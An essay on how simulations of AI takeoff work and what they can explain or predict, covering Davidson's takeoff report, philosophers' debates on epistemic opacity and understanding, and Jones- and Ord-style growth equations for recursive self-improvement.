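# Understanding and prediction in simulations of AI takeoff

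## What takeoff simulations are and what people ask of them

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of the world's cognitive work, or part of AI research, to far exceeding human ability. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so researchers who want to know how long one might last build simulations. A takeoff simulation is a set of equations for AI progress that a computer solves step by step, usually many times with different input values.

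Researchers define the start and end of takeoff differently, so an estimate of its length means little without those definitions. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the switch and could make it within a year if they treated it as a priority. Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. A one-off win such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* used "takeoff" for the period from human-level AI to superintelligence, which leaves out most of what interests Davidson. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation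 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has milestones that run from an Automated Coder (an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project) to an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### The feedback loop

The argument for expecting a takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under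 control. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* includes this condition when it quotes the passage, but shorter quotations leave it out.

The loop that modellers study today can start much earlier than Good's, which began with a machine that already beats everyone at everything. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this loop recursive self-improvement, and uses the term for the whole range from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. Researchers have already used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks and to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices. Each such gain makes the next AI system a little better or cheaper, and that system can then take on a little more of the research.

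A loop like this need not explode. If each machine improved on its predecessor by half as much as the one before, the gains would run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total would never pass 2. Good's argument doesn't specify a rate of improvement, so it cannot distinguish that case from an explosion. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended. Nobody did, but that doesn't affect his argument about machines designing machines, which is about what happens after the first one is built.

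### A simulation worked by hand

To predict a date from a feedback loop, a modeller needs a quantity, a rule for how fast it changes, and a time step. One such quantity is algorithmic efficiency, usually written A, which is the inverse of the training compute (computing power spent on training) needed to reach a given capability. If a laboratory can match last year's system with half the compute, A has doubled. In a simple example, A is 1 today and grows at a yearly rate of 0.6 times A, on the assumption that better AI does more research. The 0.6 is a parameter, a number the modeller must supply before the run begins. The time step is the period over which the calculation treats the rate as constant, here half a year.

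| Step | A at the start | Yearly rate (0.6 × A) | Gain in half a year | A at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 1.300 |
| 2 | 1.300 | 0.780 | 0.390 | 1.690 |
| 3 | 1.690 | 1.014 | 0.507 | 2.197 |

The gains grow even though the rule stays the same, because each gain raises the rate for the next step. If the rate had stayed at 0.6, with no feedback, A would have reached only 1.9 after the same eighteen months.

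Half a year is a coarse step because the AI improves during that time, but the calculation doesn't include the improvement until the next row. Fifteen steps of a tenth of a year cover the same period and end at about 2.40, while the exact solution of the equation is 2.46. Modellers can shrink the step until the answer stops changing.

To turn this into a date, the modeller picks a threshold that counts as the milestone, say A = 10. A passes 10 at the ninth half-year step, so the simulated date is four and a half years from now. The large simulations do the same with more quantities. Davidson's, for example, tracks software, hardware, spending on training runs and world output. Each has its own rule, and some affect the others.

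The 0.6 above is made up. Real modellers have better grounds for their numbers, but not always much better. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One of Davidson's key parameters is the gap in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) between an AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks and one that could perform them all. His best guess is a factor of ten thousand, but he finds anything from about ten to about a hundred million plausible.

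### Many runs and a spread of dates

With parameters this uncertain, a single simulation shows very little, so modellers use a Monte Carlo run. The computer draws each parameter at random from a distribution the modeller chose, runs the simulation, and records the date on which it crosses the threshold. It repeats this, often thousands of times. Modellers usually report the resulting dates by percentile. The 10th percentile, for example, is the date by which a tenth of the simulations have crossed the threshold, and the 50th is the date by which half have.

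The small example shows how such lists can become lopsided. With the parameter at 0.6, the milestone takes four and a half years. Doubling the parameter to 1.2 shortens the wait by two years, to two and a half, while halving it to 0.3 lengthens the wait by four years, to eight and a half. A modeller who is equally unsure in both directions about the speed of progress therefore gets a long tail of late dates.

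Davidson's results have that shape. Among runs that reach full automation by 2100, the median run takes 2.9 years to go from 20% to 100% automation of the general economy. A tenth of the runs take 0.8 years or less, and another tenth take 12.5 years or more. A single run with every parameter at its best guess takes about 5 years, which is longer than the median. Part of the difference arises because some parameter values cannot occur together. If full automation needs little effective compute, the gap below it cannot be enormous, which lowers the typical gap across the whole set of runs. Davidson also allowed for the chance that AI automates software and hardware research more easily than the rest of the economy, and that shortened the median further.

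Percentiles such as "a tenth of runs finish within ten months" describe the results of one set of equations and one person's distributions. Drawing new parameters doesn't test the equations, so if 0.6 times A is the wrong rule, ten thousand runs will all repeat the mistake. Some modellers therefore adjust the output by judgement before stating their own view. Davidson moved his 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 20, partly to allow for delays in training and deploying AI that his equations leave out.

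### Forecast, explanation and guidance

People want at least three things from a model like this, often all at once: a forecast, an explanation and guidance. A forecast gives the date of some event, or the odds of various dates. An explanation gives the reason progress speeds up, and people can also use it to work out what would happen if a cause were different. Guidance helps people choose what to do, such as whether to restrict AI's part in research or limit computing power instead.

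Modellers mix these aims when they describe their work. The AI Futures Project hopes to be less unprepared for what happens, which requires a forecast, but it also wants to lay out its reasoning openly and find out which arguments matter most. Ord counts a model of explosive growth as successful if it predicts the rise much better than equally simple alternatives and also explains why the rise is so fast.

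A forecast can exist without an explanation, as tide tables show. A thirteenth-century table from St Albans gives times for the "flood at London Bridge". According to *Tidal science before and after Newton* (Woodworth, 2023), its rule puts high water 3 hours 48 minutes after the moon crosses the meridian at new and full moon, and adds 48 minutes for each day after that. The rule is a starting value and an increment, much like the table above. Four centuries later John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, combined measured times of high water in the Thames with his knowledge of the orbits of the moon and sun to produce a London tide table for 1683 to 1688.

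Isaac Newton published his gravitational account of the tides in 1687. Earlier explanations were mostly bad. Galileo attributed the tides to the Earth's rotation and orbit, which implies one high tide a day, but most coasts have two. The Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher proposed that nitrous vapours from the moon drove water through hidden underground passages. Flamsteed could make his table without settling any of this. Good theory did help later. In the eighteenth century the Holden family based its Liverpool tables on a method that Daniel Bernoulli had developed from Newton's work, and adjusted it using four years of local observations. Still, Rossiter (2011) remarks in *The History of Tidal Predictions in the United Kingdom before the Twentieth Century* that people who need tide tables for practical purposes have seldom also wanted to understand tides fully.

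A forecast based only on a pattern can fail where conditions differ from those in which the pattern was observed. Mariners in James Cook's day described a tide with two numbers, its range and its delay behind the moon. This works well on European coasts, where the two daily tides are much alike, but off Queensland they differ. Woodworth reports that this inequality puzzled Cook and was a factor in the near sinking of his ship, the *Endeavour*, in June 1770. Mariners could at least check their rule against two tides a day. A takeoff forecast is in a worse position, because it concerns conditions nobody has seen and there are no earlier takeoffs to check it against.

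Guidance requires more than a pattern. The St Albans rule would not have helped someone who wanted to know how dredging the Thames would shift high water. The three-step example has the same problem. Suppose A has risen from 1 to 2.197, as the table shows. One modeller believes that AI did the research and each gain fed the next. Another believes that AI contributed nothing and the laboratory simply spent 30% more on human researchers every half-year. Both reproduce every number in the table, and if the budget keeps growing, they will also agree on the date of the milestone. But if a government bans the use of AI in AI research, progress will stop if the first modeller is right and continue unchanged if the second is. The government could not work out which to expect from the forecast alone, even if the forecast were perfect.

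Philosophers have terms for what the two modellers might have or lack. Representational understanding is a grasp of why a process behaves as it does, based on a model whose parts correspond to the causes, so that one can say what would happen if a cause changed. Pragmatic understanding is skill in using a model to predict or control something without being able to follow why the model gives its results. A computation is epistemically opaque when a person cannot inspect or follow its relevant steps. Anyone can follow the three rows above, but thousands of runs with dozens of interacting parameters are much harder to follow.

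### Why the question is live in late 2026

Laboratories now use AI for a good deal of their own research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 17 September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously. These figures are the company's own measurements, and even if they are right, they don't measure how much faster the research has become. Research in which AI leads a quarter of the tasks could run much faster than before, or hardly faster at all if the remaining three quarters still limit the pace. Estimating the speedup from AI's share of the work requires a model of the research process.

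*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, President Trump rejected the idea of new rules (Shirin Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Bloomberg). On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and try out a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model for research on improving future ones (*Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Business Standard).

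How much a 14-day wait would slow a takeoff depends heavily on the generation time, which is the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. If the wait adds its full length to each trip, a one-year trip becomes about 4% longer and a one-month trip almost 50% longer.

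## What it means to understand something through a simulation

Anyone can check the three-row calculation of algorithmic efficiency by hand, but not a climate model or ten thousand runs of a takeoff simulation. Philosophers of science have argued for two decades about how much this matters. Some think a scientist who cannot follow a computation loses the understanding that a good theory gives. Others think scientists can gain a practical kind of understanding by working with the computation until they know how it behaves.

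### Computations that nobody can follow

Much of the debate starts from *Extending Ourselves*, a 2004 book by the philosopher Paul Humphreys about how computers changed scientific method. Humphreys called a simulation epistemically opaque when most of the steps between its initial and final states "are not open to direct inspection and verification". In his view, scientists traditionally understood a model by breaking the route from input to output into steps and checking that each was acceptable, alone and in combination with the others. A long computation has too many steps to check this way.

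Humphreys made the definition more precise in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that both versions depend on the person. A modeller who has worked with a program for a year knows more of it than a newcomer, so it is less opaque to her, but her abilities limit how far she can reduce the opacity. Humphreys thought that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group could reproduce so many computations.

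Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that it isn't clear what an "element" is. If it is a large piece of work, such as calculating the state of the climate on a certain date, there are few elements and a scientist can know the result of each, so the simulation isn't opaque. If it is a single addition, there are too many to know, but it's hard to see why anyone would need to know them. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed that a simulation is opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart agrees that this is true of most simulations, but he thinks it covers only part of the problem. Programmers know they can't redo the arithmetic, so they test the program on problems whose solutions they know.

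To show what else is missing, Beisbart imagines a "super-scientist" called Susan who knows every relevant computation in a run and has checked them all. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next. But she may still be unable to tell that the earlier value was the reason for the later one, or to say what would have happened if one step had gone differently. He counts both abilities as part of understanding.

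He therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is hard for average scientists, who have built the program and just run it for the first time, to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, which predicted that the global average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. In one sense the scientists can easily know why, because they know the starting state and the equations and have good evidence that the program solves the equations correctly. Understanding why is much harder, because they would have to be able to work out how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what change to the model would reduce the rise to 0.32 metres.

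A simulation can have simple rules and still produce outcomes that people struggle to understand. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The rules take a minute to learn, but Beisbart notes that people still find it very hard to understand how the outcomes arise. A takeoff simulation could also be hard to understand, even if its author published every equation and each one was easy to read.

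One might object that scientists can find out what different clouds would do by changing the clouds and running the program again. Part of Beisbart's reply is that this can take a lot of computing time. Some climate models trace 400 years in half-hour steps, or about seven million steps. A low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours of processor time to simulate one month, and at that rate 400 years would take more than two years. This part of the reply has little force against takeoff simulations, which modellers often run thousands of times.

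His other reasons do carry over. People mostly learn qualitative lessons from repeated runs, such as that rainfall increases when some parameter does, but they often need to know by how much. They also learn only about changes within the model, which is true of Monte Carlo runs as well.

Being able to explain why an output arises also helps researchers recognise mistakes. Durán (2017), in *Varying the explanatory span*, describes a simulated satellite that stretches and contracts as it orbits a planet. The plotted results show spikes on a line that drifts steadily downwards. The spikes represent what tidal stress would do to a real satellite. The drift comes from a rounding error, although it looks like a trend towards a circular orbit. Durán concludes that researchers should explain a simulation's results before using them to explain the world. The coarse half-year steps in the previous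 section's worked example also produced a small artefact.

### The gold wire

Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, is much more hopeful about what people can learn from repeated runs. His main example is a simulation of a nickel tip approaching a sheet of gold, which the Georgia Tech physicist Uzi Landman and his co-workers published in *Science* in 1990. They used molecular dynamics, a method that calculates the forces atoms exert on one another, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. They calculated the forces from well-known physics.

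As the tip came close, gold atoms jumped from the sheet onto the nickel. When the researchers simulated pulling the tip away after contact, a wire of gold atoms about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) in size formed between the tip and the sheet. Landman said in an interview that this amazed them, because "gold is not supposed to do this". Some years later, experimenters confirmed the predicted wire with atomic force microscopy, which uses a very fine probe to examine a surface.

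Lenhard's second example, also from Landman's group, is about lubricants. In a nanometre-sized gap between two sliding surfaces, the simulated long-chain molecules formed ordered layers that behaved more like a soft solid than a fluid, and friction rose. The researchers then made the gap's width oscillate. Molecules moved between the gap and the lubricant outside it, the layers became disordered, and friction fell.

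Lenhard doesn't think these simulations explained anything in the usual sense. The laws in the program produced the wire, but so did the work of turning those laws into something a computer could run. Nobody can see how the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, leads to a gold wire. Lenhard calls this the "complexity barrier". People may know the laws that govern the atoms and still be unable to work out what a large number of atoms will do. The physicist Richard Feynman said he understood an equation if he could work out what its solutions were like without solving it, which Landman's group could not do.

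The researchers could still vary the motion of the surfaces to find out when friction falls, and Lenhard says that a researcher who does enough of this develops a feeling for the model's behaviour. He calls this pragmatic understanding, and he thinks it is enough to give engineers reliable design rules. He compares it to medical research on animals, where researchers cannot follow everything that happens inside an animal but have learned how to do experiments that help in treating people.

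Lenhard also replies to Humphreys's point about steps. Simulation programs are highly modular, so people probably could take them apart, but researchers accept them as a whole rather than module by module. They adjust the parameters jointly until the model gives a reasonable description of, say, nickel touching gold. Density functional theory, which replaces many interacting electrons with an average density, also depends on parameters adjusted through numerical experiments, because in most cases nobody can determine its central quantity exactly. He nevertheless credits the method with helping to turn giant magnetoresistance, then an obscure physical effect, into miniature hard disks within a few years.

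Landman's group learned to control the friction of a simulated lubricant, but someone would have to build the device to find out whether the same method works in a real hard disk. Lenhard moves rather quickly from control of a model to control of a phenomenon, though he sees the difficulty. He asks what makes an opaque simulation valid and answers that experience with the real world is "pivotal". For example, engineers plan new aircraft with simulations, but they also test prototypes carefully.

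### The sense of understanding

The philosopher Jaakko Kuorikoski distrusts the sort of "feeling" for a model that Lenhard describes. In *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding* (2009 preprint of a chapter published in 2011), he argues that people who assess simulations often confuse the sense of understanding with understanding itself. The sense of understanding is an experience, such as the feeling that a result is no longer puzzling, whereas other people can test whether someone understands, largely by asking what would happen if things were different. Kuorikoski wants to replace appeals to the experience with explicit criteria of explanatory relevance. *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, similarly bases its view of models on a counterfactual account of explanation, in which explaining something roughly means saying how it would change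 if something else did.

People are bad at telling the two apart in their own case. The psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to write out how the devices worked. Many lowered their ratings after trying. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* draws on these experiments to argue that scientists, too, sometimes overestimate how detailed, coherent and deep their understanding is.

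Takeoff simulations make it easy to mistake familiarity with the program for an understanding of takeoff. Suppose someone moves a slider that controls one parameter and immediately sees the forecast date change. After an afternoon of this, she can often guess which way the date will move. Her guesses have improved, but only as predictions of what the program will do.

The two modellers from the previous section could both become fluent in this way, but they would still give opposite answers about a ban on using AI in AI research. Neither modeller's fluency is evidence about which of them is right.

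Repeated runs can still be useful. According to Beisbart, Kuorikoski accepts that scientists can find out what would happen if something were different by running a modified program. He disagrees with Lenhard mostly about what should count as success. A takeoff modeller who wanted to meet Kuorikoski's standard could write down what she expects a change to do before running the modified simulation. That would at least test her understanding of the simulation. To test her understanding of AI progress, she would need to compare the result with evidence from outside the simulation.

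### Evidence that a model resembles the world

A modeller could follow every step of a program, pass all of Kuorikoski's tests on it, and still know very little about AI. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, thinks this is usually a more serious problem than not understanding the program. She calls it link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent.

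She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which anyone can run with two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. A coin stays put if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise the player moves it to the nearest empty square. The player repeats this until no coin has to move. By then the board is segregated, even though the rule would have allowed every coin to have mostly unlike neighbours.

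The rule is easy to understand, but when Schelling introduced the model, nobody had evidence that preferences like these determine where people actually move. He had a "how-possibly" explanation, meaning he had shown one way segregation could arise without institutional racism. To explain why a particular city is segregated, researchers needed evidence about the people who live there. Limited evidence of that kind came many years later, and it made the model more explanatory, although the model was no easier to understand than before.

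Sullivan then compares three neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. She considers all three about equally opaque. The first classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to melanoma, so they can use the network to help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

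Another network, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers trained it on about 700,000 patients and tested it on 78 conditions, and it improved predictive accuracy by 15%. But it predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, which should have been easy. The developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test didn't distinguish the people who would develop it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. Researchers can still use it to find patterns worth investigating, but it doesn't explain why a patient gets ill.

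The last network predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given photographs of one gay and one straight person, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers thought this supported a theory linking sexual orientation to hormone exposure before birth. But the network relied partly on grooming and the conventions of dating-profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. The network was accurate but gave no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

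Sullivan's argument applies quite directly to takeoff. A modeller who publishes her code and explains every line makes her model less opaque, but she gives no evidence that AI research works as the code assumes. Without that evidence, she is in the position Schelling was in at first. She can show how progress might accelerate, which is worth knowing, especially if someone claims that it couldn't.

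Sullivan's argument has limits. She agrees that people can understand very little from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs. Her comparison between Schelling's model and neural networks is also imperfect. In Schelling's model, we can ignore the path of a single coin because we know the rule that moves all of them. Nobody writes down a comparable rule for a trained network, and Sullivan acknowledges that its developers have less control over it. Takeoff simulations are more like Schelling's model in this respect, since modellers choose the equations themselves.

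Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, disagrees with Sullivan about what is missing. She regards machine learning models as well grounded in evidence because they find real dependencies in real data. But nobody knows which causal mechanisms produce those dependencies, a problem she calls "mechanism uncertainty". She would treat the networks as phenomenological models, which describe how things are related without explaining why.

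A forecaster who extends a trend line through past improvements in algorithmic efficiency has mechanism uncertainty. Her data may be good, but she doesn't know what caused the improvements or whether those causes will continue. A takeoff simulation in which AI labour speeds up research has the opposite problem. Its equations specify the mechanism, but the modeller may have little evidence that it operates in laboratories, or that it is as strong as she assumed.

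### Skill with a model

More recently, Stuart has defended a stricter version of Lenhard's idea of pragmatic understanding. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science* argues that being able to do something isn't enough. A person with excellent eyesight can see more detail than someone with slightly worse eyesight, but doesn't understand more as a result. A doctor who can find a tumour in an x-ray does have understanding, because she learned to do it through deliberate practice and could teach it to someone else.

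Stuart defines a person as having pragmatic understanding of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully to achieve her goals, and if she deserves credit for having gained those skills. Pragmatic understanding comes in degrees. A skill is better developed if it still works when conditions change, or if it leads to more successes.

Pragmatic understanding doesn't require a correct theory. Early chemists explained combustion using phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, but they could control and measure combustion reactions skilfully, so Stuart would say they had pragmatic understanding. But he thinks explanatory understanding usually requires some skill, because a person hasn't grasped an explanation if she can't use it to draw new conclusions. Someone who could recite the equations of a takeoff model but couldn't work anything out from them would not understand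 much.

Stuart also says that pragmatic understanding is always *of* something. A pianist understands what one can do with a piano. By the same reasoning, a person who has spent a year with a takeoff simulation understands what one can do with that simulation. This skill can be valuable because she may know which assumptions make almost no difference to the takeoff date and which could move it by decades, and this could save other people a lot of pointless argument.

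A takeoff modeller can practise on her model as often as she likes, but she has never had a chance to practise on a takeoff, so we shouldn't assume she is as skilled in dealing with takeoff itself. The phlogiston chemists, by contrast, managed with a false theory because they could see whether each reaction went as they intended, and change what they did next time.

### From gold to takeoff

Landman's group had two advantages that takeoff modellers lack. A great deal of evidence already supported the laws in their program, and experimenters could eventually examine real gold.

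The years between the simulation and its confirmation are a useful comparison. The researchers had an opaque model and a very surprising result that no experiment yet supported. They might have made an error, but the program used well-tested physics, so they had some reason to think the result was about gold.

Suppose a takeoff simulation gives an equally surprising result, such as AI going from automating a fifth of cognitive work to all of it in three weeks. Nobody has established a law for how fast research goes when AI does most of it, so the modeller has much less reason to think she has learned something about AI and not just about her equations. If she rejects the result because it seems too fast, she is relying on the intuitions that the model was supposed to improve, but accepting it because the model produced it means trusting equations that nobody has tested in those conditions.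 Davidson's adjustment of his 90th percentile was reasonable, but he had also chosen the inputs, so his judgement wasn't an independent check.

The surprise also made the eventual confirmation more impressive. When modellers adjust parameters until a simulation reproduces things they have already seen, the match proves little. Landman's group could not have adjusted their simulation to produce the wire, because they didn't expect it. A takeoff model's prediction about AI research would be similarly impressive if the modellers found it hard to believe and it then came true.

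Modellers can test parts of a model before a takeoff is complete, by comparing them with data on how fast algorithms have improved or by measuring how much AI speeds up researchers now. These comparisons are worth making, but they all come from the period before takeoff. Landman warned that nobody could extrapolate from the behaviour of fluids at large scales to their behaviour in very small spaces. Experience with oil in ordinary machines would not have revealed that a lubricant could act like a soft solid in such spaces. Research in which AI leads a quarter of the tasks may be an equally poor guide to research in which it does all of them, or it may be a good one, and nobody has the evidence to say which.

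A defender of Lenhard could reply that people might learn to control a takeoff while it happens. If it is gradual, laboratories could make a small change, compare the effect with the model's prediction, correct the model and try again. This would be a bit like testing an aircraft prototype. I think this is the best case for pragmatic understanding of takeoff, but it depends on how long the takeoff lasts. There would be time for many corrections in ten years, but perhaps for none in three weeks. So before people could rely on learning as they go, they would need some idea of how long the takeoff will last, which is what they wanted to learn from the model.

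### Four questions for any takeoff model

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about a takeoff model:

1. Can a person say why the output arises?
2. Do the model's parts match real causes?
3. Does the model answer what-if questions correctly?
4. Have its forecasts come true?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. Long before there was evidence about real preferences, anyone could explain why Schelling's board became segregated. Landman's group correctly predicted a gold wire but couldn't explain it. The two modellers who disagree about a ban could have identical forecasting records.

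*Understanding social science simulations* proposes that simulations resembling thought experiments provide more understanding than those resembling laboratory experiments, because the first kind gives well-founded answers to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Among takeoff models, a single growth equation that a person can solve on paper comes closest to a thought experiment.

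## What small equation models explain about takeoff

Most of the small equations that people use for takeoff descend from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. He related the speed of technological progress to the number of researchers and to how far technology had already come. Modellers of AI let algorithmic efficiency, A, stand for the technology and L for research labour:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

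Here δ (delta) is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, because people working at the same time can duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. The exponent β (beta) is above 0, because ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Ord calls these the stepping-on-toes and fishing-out effects.

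The effect of β is clearest in percentage growth, which is the rate of change divided by A. If β is 0.5, then once A has quadrupled, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth they did before. To restore the earlier rate, the laboratory needs about 2.7 times as many researchers, because 2.7^0.7 is about 2. A fixed staff therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones explained the exponential growth of technology by the exponential growth of the population.

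In this example, multiplying research effort by 2.7 multiplies A by four. The return to research is the long-run percentage increase in A from a 1% increase in research effort. In Jones's equation, it equals λ divided by β, which is 1.4 here.

### When better algorithms supply the labour

AI changes the result because a more efficient AI system also supplies more research labour. If K is the compute that runs AI researchers, and each unit of it supports A of them, then L = K × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

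rate of change of A = δ × K^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If K stays fixed, everything in front of A is constant, so the growth exponent p, the power of A in this kind of equation, is 1 + λ − β, or 1.2 in the example. A fourfold gain in A now brings four times the labour, and the laboratory needs only 2.7 times as much to keep percentage growth steady, so growth speeds up. If β were 0.9, the laboratory would need about six times the labour but get only four times, so percentage growth would slow down.

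This comparison is the test for an explosion that Good's argument lacked. In this model, p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is also when the return to research is above 1. The two modellers who disagreed about banning AI from AI research could also use the model to trace their disagreement to L. One thinks L is K × A, and the other thinks it is the number of people employed.

Published estimates of the return to research fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from computer vision, and 1.89 from language models. All but the last have ranges that include 1.

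### Why p above 1 gives singular growth

Growth is singular if it would reach infinity at a finite date. The table gives exact solutions for four values of p, with A starting at 1 and the made-up constant of 0.6 from the earlier worked example.

| p | Each doubling takes | A reaches 10 after | A reaches 1,000 after | A reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long as the last | 7.2 years | 102 years | never |
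| 1 | the same time as the last | 3.8 years | 11.5 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.1 years | 6.2 years | 8.3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 2.3 years | 3.2 years | 3.3 years |

When p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. These times add up to a finite total, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on does, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The curves for p = 1.2 and p = 1 look similar for the first three years and then diverge.

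Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Modellers generally expect something to stop the process first, and they use the equation to describe what happens before then. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) likewise expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before the singularity, though nobody knows at what point.

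### Faster than exponential, but not singular

Modellers make the speed of AI research a power of A because powers are convenient, though nothing about the research requires it. Under this assumption, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that with other equations, growth can be faster than exponential without doing so.

In his example, A grows at a rate of A × log A. Its percentage growth rate is then log A, which rises by the same amount every time A doubles. Successive doublings therefore take times roughly proportional to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. These fractions have no finite total, because the third and fourth add up to more than ½, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. A would outgrow every exponential but would not reach infinity at any finite date.

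An equation like this could arise if A measured the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number because they learned a little from each other. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, thought this form was more plausible than a power above 1. But Ord notes that the range of such equations is narrow, and that a small stepping-on-toes or fishing-out effect could push growth outside that range. He says the possibility would be of only minor interest if feedback really were continuous.

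### Trips around the loop take time

Shrinking the half-year step gave a better answer in the worked example at the start, but Ord argues that real feedback loops also have steps, and that it is a mistake to shrink those to nothing. If AI finds a better way to pretrain models (the first and largest stage of training), nobody benefits until someone has trained a model that way. Similarly, if a microphone and a speaker were 30 metres apart, the volume of their feedback would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second. People can ignore steps that short, but some steps in AI research last months or years.

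Suppose that each year's gain is A squared, starting from A = 1. A continuous equation with this rule reaches infinity after exactly one year. If one trip around the loop takes a year, A has only reached 2 by then, and the next four trips take it to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A can't reach infinity by any date, because only finitely many trips come before it and each adds a finite amount.

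Singular growth therefore requires the generation time, the time one trip takes, to shrink towards zero. By Ord's theorem, growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A do not. Infinitely many trips then happen before a certain date and carry A past every finite level. Both conditions are needed, because only finitely many trips would happen before any date if the generation times had no finite total, and A would stay below some ceiling if the gains had a finite total.

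The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an example in 1985, and Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of this kind of growth in AI self-improvement. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals, and Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the research that produced the doublings. Each doubling would then make the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. If the first took two years, all the doublings together would take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years, and the singularity would come at the end of that time.

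If each doubling takes half as long as the last, p is 2. In Jones's equation, this would require λ to be 1 and β to be 0, meaning that researchers never got in each other's way and ideas never got harder to find. Ord objects that faster chips have taken more and more labour and capital, and that a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture however quickly someone designs it.

Larger gains can't produce a singularity if generation times shrink too slowly. Suppose the trips take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and each trip multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth trip, about two years in, it has more than 600 digits. But there is no singularity, because the trip times have no finite total. Now suppose the trips shorten slightly faster (the nth takes 1/n^1.01 years), but add only 1, ½, ⅓ and so on to A. By Ord's theorem, this growth is singular,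 but the singularity comes after about a hundred years, and a year before it, A is still below 500.

The second and third numbers in that comparison matter to anyone who uses the theorem, because the theorem gives the conditions for a vertical asymptote, while people who are worried about takeoff mostly want to know how much will happen in the next few years. Ord himself points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

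### The explosion Ord expects

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can already redesign its scaffold, the software that manages its prompts and tools, in seconds. But this loop improves only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so it would probably run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stayed the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

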